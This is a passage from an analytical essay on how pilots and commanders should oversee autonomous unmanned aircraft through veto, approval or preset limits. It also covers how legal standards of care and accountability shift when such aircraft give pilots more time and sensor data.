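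A veto is useful only if the pilot has time to use it. Suppose the software announces five attacks and will begin them all in 20 seconds. If the pilot needs eight seconds to check each attack, he or she can check two, and the other three go ahead unchecked. If each attack needed approval, those three would wait. The software could allow 40 seconds so that the pilot can check all five, but the team would then lose much of the speed that justified using a veto instead of requiring approval.

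Jamming is the main reason to set limits before the flight. If a team stops attacking whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop its attacks by jamming its links, perhaps when the pilot most needs help. Setting limits early also gives a commander hours to consult lawyers and intelligence officers, whereas a pilot in combat has only seconds to decide.

The commander, however, has to judge a situation before it happens. A commander who orders the team to attack any fighter in a certain area for half an hour is assuming that friendly fighters will stay out of it and that the software won't mistake an airliner for a target. Tighter limits reduce the danger of a mistake but also prevent the team from responding to more of the threats it meets.

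The right kind of human control depends on the decision the team is making. The pilot, or another authorised person, should approve attacks on crewed aircraft and ground targets, because mistakes in these attacks are the most likely to kill the wrong people. Supervision makes more sense than approval for shooting at incoming missiles, because waiting for approval is dangerous. Limits set in advance are suitable for sacrificing aircraft and for attacks that the pilot approved before the link failed.

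### Does less danger mean a higher standard of care?

In a 2025 article for the Lieber Institute, the international law researcher Davit Khachatryan argues that unmanned aircraft will make the law more demanding for pilots. He reasons from the principle that attackers are judged by the information reasonably available to them. A pilot who is dodging missiles has little time to check a target, so the law requires less. If unmanned aircraft draw the missiles away and send back sensor data, the pilot has more time and information, and further precautions become feasible. A mistake that would once have been excusable may then count as carelessness, which Khachatryan calls the "accountability paradox".

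For example, a pilot under fire might have five seconds to look at a missile launcher and might overlook a bus parked beside it. With decoys drawing the fire, the pilot might have 30 seconds and a second camera that clearly shows the bus. If the pilot attacked without checking that camera, the attack would be much harder to excuse. The effect is greatest for ground targets, since there are usually fewer civilians to look for in air combat over the sea.

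This reasoning is sound if the pilot gains time, which is uncertain. In the workload model described earlier, unmanned aircraft added to the pilot's work. If decoys save 20 seconds of evasive flying but the team's requests and messages take up 25, the pilot has five seconds less to check the target. Meanwhile, the unmanned aircraft would have recorded more information about the target. A court that looked only at the recordings might blame the pilot for missing something he did not have time to see.

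Khachatryan recognises part of this problem. He warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when it conflicts with one's own judgement, and expects pilots to trust unmanned aircraft more after those aircraft have protected them. Jamming or false signals may also corrupt the data, and a pilot supervising several aircraft may not notice. He thinks the pilot might still be legally accountable, because the aircraft were supposed to make the situation clearer.

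That would be unfair to a pilot who had no practical way to detect the error. The standard of care should depend on what the pilot could check, which may be much less than the team recorded. The duty of precaution also applies to those who plan attacks, so commanders should answer for how many aircraft they ask one pilot to supervise. Designers are also partly responsible, since the directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand.

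Khachatryan proposes safeguards that would help divide the responsibility. Armed forces would repeat the legal review after important software updates and test whether pilots can still override the aircraft under jamming. The aircraft would keep tamper-evident records of the software version, the data sent to the pilot and the time of each warning. Investigators could then distinguish a pilot who ignored a warning for 20 seconds from one who received it two seconds before the missile launched.
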